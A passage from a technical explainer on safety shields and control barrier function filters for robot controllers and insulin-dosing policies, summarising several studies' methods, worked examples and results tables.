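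Shirwatkar and colleagues tested this on a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot. In simulation, the floor was littered with objects the size of phones, packages and cables. The system substantially reduced contact with them compared with the original plan, and did better than two safety filters that used a simplified model of the robot. But more computation did not always make it safer, as these results for one version of the search show:

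| Rounds of search | Computing time | Plans with a predicted violation | Time steps with actual contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130 ms | 12.8 | 29.5 |
| 3 | 259 ms | 9.1 | 28.6 |
| 6 | 639 ms | 6.5 | 45.8 |

Six rounds of search produced the best plans but also the most contact, because the search took 639 milliseconds. In that time, the policy made about 32 decisions based on the old plan, so the new plan was out of date when it arrived.

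Even with the best setting, the robot touched obstacles in nearly 30 time steps. Most of these contacts happened while a leg was swinging between two safe footholds or when the policy took an unplanned extra step. Shirwatkar and colleagues therefore claim no formal guarantee. The real robot completed all its runs among boxes, poles and small objects. The method assumes that the shape and position of every obstacle are known in advance, which would not be the case for a robot in an unfamiliar building.

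### When no safe action is left

The shield for the water tank can never run out of permitted actions, but many practical shields can. When no permitted action remains, the shield of Nikonova and colleagues allows any action. In the lookup table of Yan and colleagues, three of the 16 rows describe a car too close to the vehicles ahead and behind and unable to change lane. In these rows, the car may only keep its speed, although the rules give no reason to think this is safe.

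Koenighofer and colleagues suggest that when a shield can find no safe action, it should use a fixed fallback, such as braking or landing, or choose the action with the lowest risk. It is better to find states with no safe action before the shield is used. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to verify in advance that a shield can produce a safe action in every state, including for rules that depend on the past, such as not driving in circles.

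A shield can also be so cautious that the system does its job badly. Koenighofer and colleagues simulated a delivery drone in wind that had a 5 percent chance of pushing it off course at each step. With a shield that allowed no risk, the drone flew all the way around a building and earned less reward. With a risk limit of 3 or 5 percent over the next 20 steps, it flew between the buildings but kept farther from the walls than an unshielded drone did. It also learned faster and earned more reward than it did without a shield.

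Computing a complete shield is feasible only for fairly small models. Koenighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states. If an engineer divides each joint of a seven-joint robot arm into 20 positions and 20 speeds, the model has 400⁷ states, or about 1.6 billion billion. For such robots, correcting each command as it comes is more practical, and the next section covers this approach. For insulin pumps, a short list of possible doses keeps the check manageable, as a later section explains.

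Large shields are also hard to inspect. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Pranger and colleagues, 2025) points out that people often find an automatically computed shield as hard to interpret as the policy it supervises. An engineer may therefore not notice that the shield's underlying model is wrong.

A correct shield can still fail if it receives wrong information. Koenighofer and colleagues note that a shield cannot ensure a vision system classifies an object correctly. In the Austin case described earlier, a shield that relied on the remote assistant's wrong answer about the school bus would have let the Waymo car drive on.

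## Correcting a robot's commands with control barrier functions

A humanoid has too many joints for a shield to check every possible action, so engineers use a safety filter that changes each command only as much as needed to keep the robot safe. Many of these filters use a control barrier function (CBF), which turns a limit on position into a limit on speed.

### How fast a gap may close

Let h be the distance between two parts of the robot, positive when they are apart. The filter requires

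dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which the gap changes and α is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The smaller the gap, the more slowly it may close.

With a gap of h = 0.04 m and α = 5 per second, the parts may approach each other at no more than 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 m/s. If the policy commands 0.5 m/s, the filter cuts this to 0.2 m/s. At a gap of 2 cm, the maximum is 0.1 m/s. If the parts don't overlap and are moving apart, the condition has no effect. If they overlap by 1 cm, h is −0.01 m and they must separate at 0.05 m/s or faster.

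Even if the parts always approach at the highest permitted speed, the gap only shrinks exponentially, as h(0)e^(−αt). A gap of 4 cm becomes 1.5 cm after 0.2 seconds and 0.3 mm after one second, but it never reaches zero. The safe region is then *forward invariant*, which means that a system that starts inside it stays inside. (Some researchers, including Kushwaha and Biron, define h with the opposite sign, so that it is negative when the system is safe.)

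The proof assumes that the filter corrects the command continuously, but a computer does so at intervals. With α = 60 per second, the filter lets parts that are 4 cm apart approach each other at 2.4 m/s. At 50 corrections per second, they would move 4.8 cm before the next correction and collide. The product of α and the interval must therefore not exceed 1. Morton and colleagues report that the intervals have a negligible effect at about 1,000 corrections per second but can cause noticeable violations at 50.

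### Finding the nearest permitted command

Usually several joints affect the same gap. Suppose turning the shoulder changes the gap by 0.3 m per radian and turning the elbow changes it by 0.1 m per radian. The policy commands −1 rad/s at the shoulder and −2 rad/s at the elbow, which would close the gap at 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5 m/s. The limit is again 0.2 m/s.

Many pairs of joint speeds meet the limit. The filter picks the pair closest to the original command by solving a *quadratic program*, which minimizes a squared distance subject to linear inequalities:

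minimize ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

Here u is the command, and dh/dt depends linearly on it. With a single limit, a short formula gives the answer. The correction to each joint's speed is proportional to that joint's effect on the gap, so the shoulder's correction is three times the elbow's. The filtered speeds are −0.1 and −1.7 rad/s, and the gap closes at 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.7 = 0.2 m/s.

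Each additional limit adds one inequality to the program, which a computer solves quickly even with many inequalities. Morton and colleagues' filters handled more than 300 inequalities at least 1,000 times a second on a desktop computer.

However, the filter doesn't plan. If a robot walks straight toward a goal directly behind a pillar, the nearest permitted command is the same movement at a lower speed. The robot slows to a halt in front of the pillar because nothing in the program rewards going around it. Kushwaha and Biron list such deadlocks, along with programs that have no solution, among the open problems of barrier methods.

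### When no command is permitted

Limits can conflict, leaving no speed that satisfies them all. Suppose a robot's hand is 4 cm in front of its chest, and a box 4 cm in front of the hand is moving toward it at 0.5 m/s. With α = 5, the hand has to retreat at 0.3 m/s or faster to satisfy the limit for the box, but at 0.2 m/s or slower to satisfy the limit for the chest.

Motor limits can have the same effect. A motor's torque changes a joint's acceleration, so it does not immediately change how fast a gap is closing. Filters that correct torques therefore apply the condition twice. The second condition is dh₂/dt ≥ −α₂h₂, where h₂ = dh/dt + αh and α₂ is a second positive constant. If a hand is approaching at the maximum permitted speed, αh, it must decelerate at a rate of at least α²h.

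With α = 5, the required braking is only 1 m/s² at a gap of 4 cm. But at a gap of 0.4 m, the permitted speed is 2 m/s and the required braking is 10 m/s². If the motors can slow the hand at only 5 m/s², the program has no solution, although the hand could still just stop in time (2²/(2 × 5) = 0.4 m). At a gap of 0.8 m, the original condition on dh/dt permits a speed of 4 m/s, which is a doomed state because the hand needs 1.6 m to stop.

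The engineer can choose a smaller α. With α = 2, the hand may approach at 1.6 m/s from 0.8 m away, which requires braking at only 3.2 m/s². But at a gap of 4 cm it may move at only 8 cm/s, which is slow for work close to the body.

A robot needs some command at every step, even when the program has no solution. Morton and colleagues therefore let the filter break a limit by an amount t, at a high price:

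minimize ‖u − u_policy‖² + ρt subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh − t and t ≥ 0

where ρ is a large penalty and each limit has its own t. The filter then always returns a command, but the guarantee becomes soft. In the example with the box, that command breaks the two conditions by a total of 0.1 m/s.

### Filtering an existing humanoid policy

Morton and colleagues built their ConstrainedMimic filters for humanoid policies that copy a reference motion, such as that of a person wearing a virtual-reality headset. They used two existing policies, TWIST2 and SONIC, without retraining them. The filters can therefore enforce limits that nobody knew about during training, such as those set by the position of a table.

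They first tested whether such policies avoid self-collision on their own. When the reference motion crossed the arms, the simulated robot's arms collided immediately. Correcting the reference did not fully prevent collisions because of the overshoot described earlier.

A filter can act before the policy, by correcting the reference motion, or after it, by correcting the motor commands. Morton and colleagues compared the two on the arm-crossing motion and on a "karate chop" toward a table. They ran 100 trials of each combination, at half to twice the normal speed. The results table shows the average share of time the robot spent violating the safety constraints.

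| What the filter corrected | Arms, TWIST2 | Arms, SONIC | Table, TWIST2 | Table, SONIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.6% | 37.7% | 20.6% | 18.9% |
| Reference motion | 8.5% | 7.5% | 12.6% | 7.6% |
| Motor commands | 0.35% | 1.24% | 0.28% | 3.10% |
| Both | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.05% | 0.29% |

Correcting the motor commands helped far more than correcting the reference, because only the motors can overshoot after that step. The deepest overlap between the arms averaged about 10 cm without a filter and less than 0.1 mm with both filters.

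On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, filtering only the motor commands allowed small violations of the table limit when the arm moved fast. The robot's real friction and mass differ slightly from the model's, and its sensors and motors add noise and delay. Using both filters also worked best on the real robot.

The filter also has to account for the robot's contact with the floor. Morton and colleagues tried a reference motion that leaned too far forward to be balanced. A filter that ignored the floor kept the center of mass above the original support area only by lifting the feet off the ground. ConstrainedMimic excludes such corrections. It also replaces the plain distance between commands with a weighted one that gives first priority to minimizing changes in the forces under the feet, then in the motion of the hands and any free foot, and then in the posture. So far, Morton and colleagues have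 tested the filter on motor commands only when both feet were known to be on the ground.

### Crouching or leaning back

A barrier condition is evaluated only for the current moment. Morton and colleagues simulated a robot walking toward a bar at head height. To avoid it, the robot could crouch forward or lean back as in a limbo dance. Both satisfy the distance limit, but the robot can keep walking in a crouch, whereas leaning back makes it lose its balance. The filter cannot predict which one will work a second later. A person controlling the robot remotely can choose, but an autonomous robot needs a planner that predicts further ahead.

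A similar problem arises when an object moves toward a standing robot. If the filter assumes that both feet stay in place, the robot can only bend away, and eventually no command avoids the collision. Morton and colleagues added a second barrier, based on a simplified model of walking, that makes the robot step aside when the object gets too close. They describe this method as safe in most cases but give no firm guarantee.

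### Using the filter in training

A filter that runs on the robot needs accurate measurements and a good model at every step. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the filter during training, so that the policy learns to stay within the limits by itself. The simulator executes the filtered command, and the policy receives a penalty with two parts. One part is the amount by which its proposed command violates the barrier condition. The other grows with the size of the correction but never exceeds 1.

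If the policy proposes approaching at 0.5 m/s and the filter cuts the speed to 0.2 m/s, the first part of the penalty is 0.3. With the setting Yang and colleagues used in their navigation task, the second part is 1 − e^(−0.3²/0.5²) ≈ 0.3, so the total is about 0.6 before weighting. The penalty is zero when a proposal needs no correction.

They tested this on a simulated point that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The table shows how often it succeeded in 1,000 random layouts.

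| Training | Filter on in use | Filter off in use |
|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | not tested | 51.4% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

The policy trained with only the filter came to depend on it. Without the filter, it did worse than a policy trained with no safety mechanism, presumably because its training had never included the results of its own proposed commands. A policy trained with both the filter and the penalty did much better without the filter, but its failure rate was still 7.3 percent, compared with 1.0 percent with the filter on.

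This policy seems to have learned safety mostly from the penalty, since training with the penalty alone gave almost the same success rate. The training filter mattered more when random disturbances affected the motion, raising the success rate from 87.6 percent to 91.7 percent. It also prevented violations during training and made learning faster.

Yang and colleagues then trained a Unitree G1 to avoid obstacles and climb stairs. For the stairs, h was the distance between the swinging foot and the front of the next step. Without a filter, the real robot steered around obstacles even when commanded to walk into them, and it climbed steps 30 cm high. A policy trained without the barrier caught its feet on steps of that height. These were demonstrations, so they don't show how often the robot would fail.

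### Penalty and filter on a walking robot

*Model-Informed Safe Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion via Step-to-Step Prediction* (Paredes and Hereid, 2026) tests a training penalty and a runtime filter, separately and together. The policy controls a simulated Digit humanoid by choosing where the next foot lands. A simple pendulum model predicts the robot's state at the end of the step, so the filter can check each foothold before the robot steps there.

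To keep the legs from colliding, the feet must land at least 8 cm apart sideways, so h is their sideways distance minus 8 cm. Because the pendulum model predicts from one footfall to the next, the barrier condition requires h at the next footfall to be at least (1 − γ) times its current value, where γ is between 0 and 1. If γ = 0.5 and the feet are 20 cm apart, h is 12 cm now and must be at least 6 cm at the next step, so the feet must land at least 14 cm apart.

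The pendulum model also predicts when the legs are about to cross mid-step. A center of mass at height H and a distance p to the side of the standing foot will pass over that foot if it moves toward the foot faster than p√(g/H), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For p = 0.1 m and H = 0.9 m, that speed is 0.33 m/s. Limiting how fast the center of mass moves toward the standing foot can therefore rule out some states in which the feet are still apart but about to collide.

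In the test, the robot walked at up to 1.2 m/s and received a strong push every three seconds. Paredes and Hereid added up how far inside the 8 cm limit the feet landed and divided the total by the worst variant's total.

| Training | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| With safety penalty | 0.13 | 0 |

The filter alone didn't eliminate violations because it corrects only the planned foothold, and the leg controller doesn't always place the foot exactly there. With the penalty, the policy learned to place the robot's feet further apart, which left a margin for these errors. With both the filter and the penalty, the robot had no violations, but its sideways speed varied more widely after each push.

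These numbers come from one trial per variant. They are good evidence that both safeguards help, but the difference between 0.13 and 0.23 is too small to show that the penalty is generally better than the filter.

### Carrying loads without a runtime filter

In *HULK*, Dang, Flores Alvarez and colleagues (2026) applied the training method of Yang and colleagues to a humanoid that carries heavy objects. Their barrier uses the *capture point*, the spot on the floor where the robot would have to support itself to come to rest. This point lies ahead of the center of mass by v/√(g/H), where v is the horizontal speed, g is gravitational acceleration and H is the height of the center of mass. At 0.3 m/s and a height of 0.7 m, the distance is 8 cm. Unlike the static balance formula in an earlier section, this formula accounts for speed. The barrier also counts the spots where the feet are about to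 land, so it allows walking.

Dang and colleagues compared two versions of the controller in simulation, one trained with the barrier and one without. The capture point's maximum distance outside the area of the feet after a push averaged 16 cm with the barrier and 25 cm without it. The largest push that the robot withstood from every tested direction rose from 110 to 130 N with the barrier, and its error in sideways speed while carrying 10 kg on each arm fell from 0.26 to 0.14 m/s. However, the version with the barrier followed walking commands less accurately when forces pulled on the robot's wrists. They trained each version only once, so part of the difference could be luck.

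The final policy runs without a filter, and Dang and colleagues state that the barrier's guarantee does not apply to it. Even in training, the filter could change a proposed joint movement by at most 30 percent of its size, so it often could not fully enforce the condition. This system uses the barrier to teach better balance, and an engineer who needs a hard limit would have to add a filter back.

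### When policy and filter work against each other

A filter can also make a robot more dangerous. In *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking*, Mohnot, Helten and colleagues (2026) had a real G1 robot reach toward a spot that a basketball partly blocked, with ConstrainedMimic's filter switched on. When the robot used a TWIST2 policy trained without the filter, it thrashed so violently that operators had to use the emergency stop in five of ten trials.

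They trace such failures to three mismatches:

- **Dynamics.** The policy learned to balance a robot that executes its commands. The filter changes those commands, often many times in a row, and puts the body in positions from which the policy has not learned to recover. In one simulation, a correction to keep the torso clear of an obstacle led to a sharp forward bend and a raised knee, and then the hand met another obstacle while the robot was still regaining its balance.
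- **Objective.** The reference motion leads through the ball. When the filter holds the hand back, the policy registers a tracking error and pushes forward again, which can make the arm oscillate. Training with the filter on does not necessarily fix this. If the filter cuts proposals of 0.5 and 2 m/s to the same 0.2 m/s, both earn the same reward.
- **Information.** The policy has no input that tells it where the ball is. Before the filter first steps in, it acts the same whether the ball is to the left or the right of the hand's path.

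Their remedy, CoFiT, continues training the policy with the filter on. It gives the policy the value of h for the nearest obstacle, how fast h is changing, and which changes to the action would help. The filter already calculates all of this. CoFiT also gives the policy a short history of the filter's corrections, and penalizes it for needing correction and for making the filter relax a limit.

Mohnot and colleagues tested several versions in simulated household scenes, with the filter on in every test. Obstacles could lie directly in the path of the reference motion. The table shows the share of time each version spent in violation and the average distance between the robot's body and the reference.

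| Continued training | TWIST2: violation | TWIST2: distance | SONIC: violation | SONIC: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter off | 23.8% | 4.1 cm | 20.5% | 7.1 cm |
| Filter on | 19.3% | 3.8 cm | 14.2% | 12.6 cm |
| Filter on, with penalties | 15.5% | 5.5 cm | 13.4% | 13.6 cm |
| Filter on, with obstacle information | 5.0% | 3.5 cm | 12.4% | 12.5 cm |
| CoFiT (both) | 1.7% | 4.3 cm | 11.3% | 13.1 cm |

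Compared with training that only switched the filter on, CoFiT cut violation time by 91 percent for TWIST2 and 21 percent for SONIC. For TWIST2, most of the improvement came from giving the policy information about the obstacle. SONIC still spent a ninth of the time in violation. It had fewer than half as many training updates as TWIST2, and it receives no feedback about its position in the room. Mohnot and colleagues suspect this lack of feedback is why it strays further from the reference.

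The violation rates are far higher than in Morton and colleagues' tests, even though the filter is the same kind. Those tests used two motions and one limit at a time. Here, the robots also walked and handled objects, in scenes designed to make them depart from the reference. A low violation rate on a few chosen motions is therefore weak evidence of how well a filter will perform in a cluttered kitchen.

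On the real robot, CoFiT completed all ten basketball trials with each policy. Compared with policies trained without the filter, it cut violation time from 47 to 8 percent for TWIST2 and from 7.6 to 5.2 percent for SONIC. Neither SONIC version needed an emergency stop. A violation didn't always mean the robot touched the ball, because the limit included a margin of about 4 cm. A motion-capture system measured the ball's position, which a robot in a home would have to find with its own cameras.

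### Learning the condition, and falling away from people

All of these filters need a formula for h and a model of how the robot moves. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) instead learns the safety condition from experience. The engineer still supplies a measure of harm, such as how far any part of the robot has entered a space reserved for a person. A neural network then predicts the worst harm that will follow if the robot takes a given action now and acts as safely as it can afterwards. If the prediction is above zero for every available action, the robot is in a doomed state.

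The filter is a second network, rewarded in training for changing the policy's action as little as possible and penalized heavily for any predicted harm above zero. If safe actions exist, it is trained to choose the one closest to the policy's action. If none exists, the same penalty pushes it toward the action with the least predicted harm, so the robot needs no separate emergency mode. The policy trains with the filter on and is rewarded only for its task.

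Zhang and colleagues first tested the learned filter on a simple system for which the best answer is known. A point has to stay within 1 m of the center and can accelerate or brake at up to 1 m/s². If it is 0.8 m from the center and moving outward at 0.8 m/s, it needs 0.8²/2 = 0.32 m to stop, so it will overshoot the limit by at least 0.12 m. The filter never broke the limit when the point started in a state from which it could stay within 1 m. From the other starting states, the overshoot averaged 0.15 m, the same as for the best possible controller.

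They then trained a simulated G1 to walk near protected spaces. Without a filter, it stayed out of them in 80.4 percent of runs. With FAITH, it stayed out in 99.95 percent and kept 97 percent of its reward. A barrier filter based on a simplified model of walking was equally safe at its strictest settings, but the robot earned less reward. At a looser setting, the robot earned as much as with FAITH and was safe in 99.7 percent of runs, so FAITH's advantage was small.

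In a harder test, the robot was pushed at the start of each run. FAITH kept it out of the protected spaces in 85.5 percent of runs, compared with 84.5 percent for the best barrier filter and 21.5 percent without a filter. The one-point difference between the two filters could be chance, but FAITH produced a new behavior in which the robot gave up its balance and fell away from the protected space when it could not both stay upright and avoid that space. Other terms in the reward had taught it to protect its head and hands.

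This is relevant to two-legged robots because they cannot respond to every fault by stopping. FAITH counts a fall as safe if the robot stays clear of the person, which is sensible for the person but may damage the robot. It also measures how far the robot enters the protected space, but not how hard it would hit someone there. Zhang and colleagues showed the same behavior on a real G1, with boxes in place of a person, but they report no failure rates for the real robot and claim no formal guarantee.

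## Enforcing glucose limits on patients the system has not met

Two patients can respond very differently to the same dose of insulin, whereas two robots of the same model move almost identically. A dosing policy therefore has to keep a new patient's glucose within limits using what it learned from other people or from a simulation.

### Learning without experimenting on patients

Learning by trial and error on a patient would involve giving dangerous doses and require more experience than any patient could supply. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* (2026) describes an experiment by Fox and colleagues that used more than 2.1 million hours of data from 30 simulated patients, or about eight years per patient. Kwon and colleagues trained each policy for 5 million decisions at five-minute intervals, or about 48 years of treatment.

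Most researchers in this field use the UVA/Padova simulator, which the universities of Virginia and Padova developed. The FDA accepts it as a substitute for animal tests of dosing algorithms. The simulator treats the body as a chain of compartments. Insulin from the pump enters one compartment under the skin, passes to a second and then reaches the blood. The amount I in a compartment changes according to

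dI/dt = u − kI

where u is the rate at which insulin flows in and k is the fraction that flows out per minute. With k = 0.02, half of a dose has left the compartment after about 35 minutes. Several compartments in a row add up to the long delay that makes insulin hard to control. The stomach and gut have compartments of their own, which delay the rise in glucose after a meal.

A virtual patient is a list of values for constants such as k, body weight and insulin sensitivity. A common version of the simulator has ten children, ten adolescents and ten adults. The policy never receives these constants, only information a real system would have, such as sensor readings and recent doses.

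### Learning from records

The alternative is offline learning from records of past treatment. Its main difficulty is that the records contain only the doses someone chose to give. Suppose they show doses of 1 to 4 units whenever glucose was near 200 mg/dL. A neural network trained on these records will also produce a value for 10 units, but that value is a guess. If the network gives the 3-unit dose a value of 10 and the 10-unit dose a value of 14, an ordinary learner chooses the 10-unit dose. In a simulator, it would try that dose and correct its estimate after glucose collapsed, but an offline learner can't test the dose.

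Offline methods therefore keep the policy close to the recorded doses. A common way is to choose the dose that maximizes

estimated value − w × (dose − recorded dose)²

With w = 0.1 and a recorded dose of 3 units, the 10-unit dose scores 14 − 4.9 = 9.1, while the 3-unit dose still scores 10, so the policy stays with 3 units. It also stays close to any mistakes in the records, and it can't find a dose that would have worked better if nobody tried it.

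Harry Emerson of the University of Bristol and colleagues tested offline learning in 2023. Their records were themselves simulated, with a conventional PID controller choosing the doses. According to *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter*, offline learning raised time in range from 61.6 to 65.3 percent, which is about 53 minutes a day, with less than a tenth of the data that learning by trial and error needed. Robohub, a robotics news site, reported in 2023 that children gained the most, an extra hour and a half a day. The policies also coped with wrong meal doses, irregular meals and compression errors, as AJMC's *Offline Reinforcement Learning Improves Time in Range via Hybrid Closed-Loop Systems* notes. (A compression error is a false reading that occurs when someone lies on the sensor.)

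Later researchers have used the records of real patients. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* describes a policy trained on 5,228 patients and tested by estimating, from other patients' records, how much reward its doses would have earned. The policy's estimated reward was 1.29 points higher than the clinicians' on 920 patients held back for testing, but only 0.39 points higher on an external group of 649 patients.

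In *Personalized Type 1 Diabetes Management*, Taku, Gupta and Singhal (2026) trained a policy on eight weeks of data from each of 12 people. They report 64 percent time in range and a mean glucose of 80 mg/dL, and conclude that the policy regulates glucose effectively. But that mean is only just above the lower limit of 70 mg/dL. If no reading is below 40, the two figures imply that at least 21 percent of readings are below 70. The clinical goal for most adults is under 4 percent, so a real patient should not receive these doses.

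### Trained on one patient, tested on nine others

Kwon and colleagues measured how much worse a policy does on new patients. They tested eight constrained learning algorithms, including CPO and the ordinary Lagrange multiplier method (PPO-Lagrangian), across three age groups and three kinds of treatment: type 1 diabetes with a pump, type 2 with a pump, and type 2 without one. For each combination of age group and treatment, they trained each algorithm on one virtual patient, then ran the resulting policy for seven simulated days on that patient and nine others in the same age group.

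The policy recommended boluses and meals, while the basal insulin stayed fixed. The simulator's own safeguards blocked any bolus when the sensor read below 70 mg/dL, required an hour between boluses and allowed at most eight a day. The table shows the averages, with Kovatchev's risk score in the last two columns.

| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk, training patient | Risk, new patients |
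|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.3 | 5.9 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.3 | 20.0 |

PCPO never learned the task. On new patients, the other seven algorithms kept glucose within limits for 8 to 13 percentage points less of the time, and ten points is 2.4 hours a day. A budget on expected violations can't prevent this, because the expectation is calculated for the patient used in training. If another patient absorbs insulin faster, the same doses lead to a different number of violations.

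All seven still exceeded the clinical goal of 70 percent time in range. Low glucose was the bigger problem. In new patients with type 1 diabetes, their rates of low-glucose events ranged from 8 to 13 percent. (These rates and the time in range add up to less than 100 percent even with high-glucose events included, so they are not simply shares of time.)

Part of the drop may have occurred because the nine other patients are harder to control than the first, whichever patient the policy trained on. Training a separate policy on each of them would have shown whether they are. Kwon and colleagues deliberately chose a severe test because data on real patients are scarce. A policy trained on many virtual patients would probably have a smaller drop, though it might have to dose more cautiously for everyone.

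### A shield with fixed thresholds and a shield that forecasts

Kwon and colleagues then added two kinds of shield to the finished policies. One uses fixed rules similar to those in commercial pumps:

- Below 70 mg/dL, it orders 15 g of carbohydrate and blocks all boluses.
- Below 100 mg/dL and falling, it blocks all boluses.
- Above 250 mg/dL, it forces a correction bolus if less than 2 units of insulin are on board.

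The other shield forecasts glucose before each decision:

1. It takes the bolus sizes that the policy rates most highly and pairs each with every available meal size.
2. It forecasts the patient's glucose for each pair, up to two hours ahead.
3. It flags a pair if the forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises above an upper threshold somewhat under 180.
4. It lowers the probability of the flagged pairs, and the policy chooses from the adjusted probabilities.

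If glucose is below 60 mg/dL, the predictive shield skips the forecast, recommends carbohydrate and discourages boluses. If glucose is between 70 and 180, another fixed rule discourages all but the two lowest bolus settings. The experiments don't separate the effect of that rule from that of the forecasts.

The forecaster adapts to each patient without retraining. It produces several forecast curves and calculates the mix that best fits the patient's recent history. If one curve predicts a fall of 10 mg/dL and another a fall of 30, and this patient's glucose usually falls by 15 in such situations, a mix of three parts of the first curve to one part of the second fits well. The shield has to rely on its fixed rules for a new patient until it has enough of their history.

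The table shows the results for new patients with type 1 diabetes.

| Policy | Shield | Time in range | Low-glucose events | High-glucose events | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | None | 78.7% | 13.3% | 2.0% | 5.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Fixed thresholds | 73.2% | 3.5% | 14.2% | 9.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Predictive | 85.8% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 3.9 |
| CPO | None | 81.7% | 12.4% | 0.3% | 4.8 |
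| CPO | Fixed thresholds | 82.7% | 1.8% | 7.1% | 6.0 |
| CPO | Predictive | 86.9% | 5.5% | 0.2% | 3.2 |

The fixed rules prevented most lows but caused many highs. Kwon and colleagues describe a cycle in which a forced correction overshoots, glucose falls too low, and the shield orders food, which raises glucose again. The simulator may make this worse because it waives the minimum time between meals when glucose is below 70. The shield can then repeat the mistake of insulin stacking with food, ordering another 15 g five minutes later, before the first has had time to act.

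The predictive shield had better time in range and a better risk score for both policies. But for all eight algorithms, the fixed rules left fewer lows in type 1 diabetes. The risk score treats 50 and 250 mg/dL as equally dangerous, so a shield can score better by allowing some extra lows if it prevents many highs. A doctor who worries mainly about seizures could reasonably prefer the fixed rules, or at least a stricter predictive shield.

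In type 2 diabetes with a pump, the predictive shield raised CPO's time in range from 82 to 95 percent and PPO-Lagrangian's from 80 to 94 percent. Without a pump, the gains were smaller and less consistent, and under three of the algorithms glucose varied more with the shield than without it. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to rescue meals, which raise glucose abruptly. With CPO, the rate of lows in this group averaged 9.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 16.6 across three training runs, so a single run could give a much better or worse result.

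The shield also needs a reasonable policy to start from. It barely improved PCPO, because it can only adjust the probabilities of doses that the policy proposes. It does not depend on patients following every recommendation. When simulated patients followed only half, shielded PPO-Lagrangian still achieved 81 percent time in range, compared with 84 percent when they followed all of them. The researchers chose the shield's strength separately for each test, based on that test's result, which slightly inflates these figures.

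The forecasts made PPO-Lagrangian's evaluation take about 40 times as long, but the five minutes between pump decisions is still enough time. Unannounced meals are a more serious obstacle. Both the policy and the forecaster receive the time and size of the next scheduled meal, which a real user may forget to enter or estimate badly. Kwon and colleagues warn that unannounced meals and acute stress could invalidate the forecasts. Other researchers are trying to remove the need for announcements. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a systematic review of such algorithms, includes one that detects meals from the glucose signal and uses reinforcement learning to choose the bolus.

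### A theorem and its implementation

Kwon and colleagues prove a guarantee for a shield that accepts only doses whose forecast stays at or above 80 mg/dL. They assume that, with probability at least 1 − α, the forecast never exceeds the true glucose by more than 10 mg/dL at any time in the forecast period. Whenever that holds, an accepted dose satisfies

true glucose ≥ forecast − 10 ≥ 80 − 10 = 70

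so glucose stays at 70 or above with probability at least 1 − α. If α is 5 percent, an accepted dose has at most a 5 percent chance of leading to low glucose within that period. Forecasts that are too low don't affect the guarantee, though they make the shield reject some harmless doses.

The 5 percent must hold in each situation, not just on average over all the doses the shield checks. A forecast that is too high is more likely to pass the check, so these errors are more common among accepted doses. Suppose the shield checks 1,000 doses, the forecast is more than 10 mg/dL too high for 50 of them, and the shield accepts 200. If the 200 include all 50, as many as 25 percent of accepted doses could lead to low glucose.

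The forecasts were also less accurate than the theorem requires. In the main test, they were off by 2.8 mg/dL on average. But in a test that reported results by patient group, the average error in type 1 diabetes was 12.8 mg/dL for adults, 16.3 for adolescents and 30.0 for children. Some of these forecasts were too low, which is harmless here. But with average errors this large, forecasts more than 10 mg/dL too high are unlikely to be rare. If a child's forecast of 80 is 30 too high, the child's glucose is 50. Adapting the forecast to the patient reduced the error by only 1 to 10 percent.

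Even with perfect forecasts, the theorem would not cover the shield that Kwon and colleagues tested, because that shield makes flagged doses less likely instead of rejecting them. It multiplies their probability by e⁻⁵, e⁻¹⁰ or e⁻¹⁵, depending on the algorithm, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the policy would choose a dangerous dose 90 percent of the time, a factor of e⁻⁵ (about 0.007) still leaves that dose a 6 percent chance. If the policy would choose it 99.9 percent of the time, the chance is 87 percent with e⁻⁵ and 0.03 percent with e⁻¹⁵. The shield makes no forecasts for bolus sizes outside the policy's top choices, so if it flags every dose it checks, it shifts probability toward doses it hasn't checked.

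The shield also pauses its forecasts while glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL. A strict version would have to reject every action in this range, even giving no insulin, because the forecast would already start below 80. Kwon and colleagues found that small errors near the threshold led to repeated, unnecessary recommendations of food, so they let the policy act alone there. The pause matters most between 70 and 80, because the simulator refuses boluses below 70. The shield discourages large boluses in that range, but a small one can go through without a forecast when glucose has the least room to fall safely.

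The case for this shield therefore rests on its measured results rather than the theorem. To get the theorem's guarantee, an engineer would have to block flagged doses outright, define a safe fallback for glucose below 80 mg/dL and widen the margin to match the errors seen in new patients. For children, the wider margin could push the threshold above 100 mg/dL, and the pump would then often withhold insulin they need.

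### Blocking, shrinking and undoing

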